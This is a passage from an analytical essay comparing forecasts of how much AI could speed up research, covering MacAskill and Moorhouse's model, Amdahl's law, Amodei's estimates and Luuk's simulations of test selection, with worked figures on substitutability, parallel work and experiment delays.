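So far, the calculation assumes that thinking is all research needs. To allow for physical work, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into two parts:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3,

where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. If P stays the same, C has to rise 80-fold to make progress ten times as fast, instead of 21.5-fold. This is the extra factor of 3.7 that they report. It covers only the start of the decade, however. Keeping up the pace also takes more thinking than before, and by the tenth year the total increase is very large:

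| Increase needed for a century in a decade | Thinking and equipment grow together | Only thinking grows |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 21.5 times | 80 times |
| By the end | 1,100 times | 22,000 times |

In their main text, MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a 10,000-fold increase, which is close to the larger figure. Ten million is still about 450 times what they need. With no new equipment, their conservative scenario would produce about 170 years of progress in the decade.

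That result depends on the formula, which assumes that thinking can replace equipment without limit. Under the formula, a laboratory that lost half its instruments could make up for them with 35% more thinking, and one that lost 99.9% of them could manage with 19 times as much. Better planning might well make up for losing half the instruments, but probably not for going from a thousand microscopes to one.

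The figure of 0.7 comes from American statistics, in which pay makes up about 70% of research spending. Some of that pay goes to technicians for manual work. More importantly, spending is a poor measure of how long experiments take. A project that spends 10% of its money on experiments can spend 90% of its time waiting for them. For example, keeping rats for a two-year cancer study may cost little compared with the scientists' salaries, but the study still takes two years.

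The economists' formula in Forethought's study of AI research can show how much this matters. Its number ρ describes how easily one input can replace another, and ρ = 0 gives the version that MacAskill and Moorhouse use. Suppose physical inputs have a weight of 0.3 and do not grow, while thinking becomes unlimited on the first day. With λ and β as before, the most progress possible in ten years is:

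| ρ | Limit on research effort, compared with today | Progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.3 times | 18 years |
| −0.4 | 20 times | 45 years |
| −0.2 | 412 times | 112 years |
| 0 | None | Unlimited |

The first row uses Amdahl's law with f = 30%. The second uses the estimate for American manufacturing and gives less than half a century of progress. So whether a century of progress in a decade is possible without more equipment depends on a number that nobody has measured for physical research.

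The amount of equipment would probably grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect strong incentives to buy more, with people running the extra experiments at first and robots later. At ρ = −0.4, having ten times as many laboratories from the start would raise the limit from 45 years to about 95, so a system that could build laboratories quickly would come close to their forecast. But new laboratories mainly let more experiments run at once, and the formula gives the same benefit for a tenfold increase in P even when experiments have to follow one another.

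### Fast and slow fields

Another reason for MacAskill and Moorhouse's optimism is that the overall pace of progress is an average over many fields. They argue that even if medicine and particle physics made no advances, mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could produce a century of progress.

Suppose half of all research is in software, which becomes 100 times as fast, and half is in medicine, which does not speed up. The average pace would then be about 50 times today's, but a treatment that now needs a year of software work followed by a year of trials would still take just over a year. So although the average is the right measure of overall progress, it is a poor way to predict when a particular treatment will arrive.

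Averages can also shift over time, as they acknowledge in a footnote. When an industry becomes very productive, people may spend a smaller share of their income on what it makes. Farming has improved enormously and is now less than 1% of the American economy. If software became almost free, further improvements to it would add less and less to the economy's total output.

### When parallel work runs out

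The most serious challenge to the forecast comes from another footnote in the same paper, which credits the point to the economist Phil Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers would presumably start with the work that is easiest to divide. Eventually, extra researchers would have almost nothing useful to do until the current experiments finished. To represent this, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace the power of S with a logarithm and leave out the assumption that ideas get harder to find. If research effort is m times what it is today, the pace becomes

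1 + 0.75 ln(m)

times today's.

This formula matches the original for small increases in effort but predicts much slower progress for large ones. Ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times as fast, compared with almost 180,000 times under the original formula before allowing for harder ideas. Each further thousandfold increase in effort adds only about five to that multiple. Making progress 100 times as fast would take more than 10^57 times the effort, so no realistic amount of thinking would be enough.

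A pace of 13 still seems to allow a century of progress in a decade, but effort takes the whole decade to grow ten-million-fold, and ideas would probably still get harder to find. With β back at 2.4 and effort growing fivefold each year, the formula gives about 38 years of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the case "no longer seems clear" on this assumption, but in the main text they still call a century in a decade more likely than not.

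Neither formula is based on observations of research at anything like this scale. Historical data cover increases of perhaps twentyfold in the number of researchers, and over that range a power law and a logarithm are hard to tell apart. The logarithmic formula also assumes that the dependencies between experiments are fixed. A system could create more parallel work by finding ways to run dependent experiments together, as in the bacterium example with its six genetic changes.

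The paper allows that a few years might pass before extra research effort leads to new technology, but argues that this would only postpone the decade of fast progress. That is true of a single delay at the beginning, but delays add up if each generation of technology needs its own tests before the next can start.

### Luuk's limit on choosing tests

Luuk instead assumes that thinking can improve the choice of tests but cannot replace or shorten any of them. In his model, β is the chance that an agent picks the best idea available instead of picking at random. When one idea in ten is helpful, a strong agent with a β of 0.9 progresses about 4.8 times as fast as a weak one with a β of 0.1. When only one in a hundred is helpful, the ratio is about 8.3, close to its ceiling of nine.

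Luuk describes this ceiling as independent of how hard the problem is. It does depend on which weak agent he chooses for the comparison. He calls β = 0.1 "regular", but nobody has measured β for human scientists, and his simulations of physical research give very different results for weaker agents:

| Weak agent's β | Ceiling on the strong agent's advantage | Advantage in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
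| 0.1 | 9 | 8.9 |
| 0.009 | 100 | 55 |
| 0.0009 | 1,000 | 82 |

The last figure is far below its ceiling because the list of ideas is finite. The agents start with 990 untested ideas, 900 of them useless, and never test the same one twice, so even an agent that chooses almost at random finishes after about 800 tests. The strong agent needs about ten. In real research the list of possible ideas has no obvious end, so the gap between choosing well and choosing at random could be much larger.

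The strong agent can also have a large advantage without being quick. In one pair of simulations, the agents begin with 70% of the useful knowledge and each test takes one unit of time. With no deliberately useless ideas on the list, the strong agent finishes in 12 units and the regular one in 22. When Luuk adds three useless ideas for every real one, the strong agent takes 13 units and the regular one 98. The advantage grows from 1.8-fold to 7.5-fold because the regular agent is slower.

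In Luuk's model, a perfect chooser runs about nine tests in both the physical and digital settings, but it needs 902 units of time in the physical setting and only 9.4 in the digital one, because each physical test takes 100 units and each digital test takes one. The result shows that perfect choices cannot remove a delay that applies to every necessary test. It is not evidence that physical research is slow, because Luuk assumed the hundredfold difference in test time.

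Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's "strongest structural commitment". He accepts that a superintelligent system might invent faster methods, but replies that each new method would need testing at the old speed. That testing does add time, though the system has to do it only once for each method. If developing a method that takes ten units needs three tests of 100 units, and the system then uses the method for all nine tests, the total is 390 units instead of about 900. Later projects can use the fast method from the beginning.

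He also argues, mistakenly, that experiments with richer results would save only a constant factor and that the ceiling already includes this saving. In the model, even the perfect chooser has to confirm useful ideas one at a time, so a system whose experiments confirmed three at once could beat it. The saving can also grow with the size of the problem, as shown by the causal example in which the number of experiments fell from 999 to ten.

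Running tests in parallel also changes the comparison, although Luuk is right that it does not shorten any single test. If the nine necessary tests formed three separate chains of three, a perfect chooser with three laboratories could finish in 300 units. With enough laboratories to test every available idea at once, the regular agent would finish just as soon, because choosing well would no longer save time. Intelligence would then help by saving money or by shortening the tests and the chains.

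### What each estimate assumes

The estimates do not measure the same thing, since Amodei considers biology, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider all technology, and Luuk simulates an abstract search. Much of the distance between their results comes from three assumptions:

| Estimate | Can thinking replace physical work? | Can work run in parallel? | What happens to latency? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
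| Amdahl's law with f = 40% | No | Only as much as it does now | Fixed | At most 2.5 times as fast |
| Amodei | A little at first, more later | Mostly, because major discoveries are largely independent | A minimum delay remains | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, main model | Yes, without limit | Yes, with some duplicated work | Ignored, except for a possible delay at the start | More than a century in a decade |
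| MacAskill and Moorhouse, footnote | Not modelled separately | Less and less as effort grows | Makes extra researchers wait | 13 times the pace for ten million times the effort |
| Luuk | No, it only improves the choice of tests | No, agents run one test at a time | Fixed, and the same for every agent | At most 9 times as fast as a "regular" agent |
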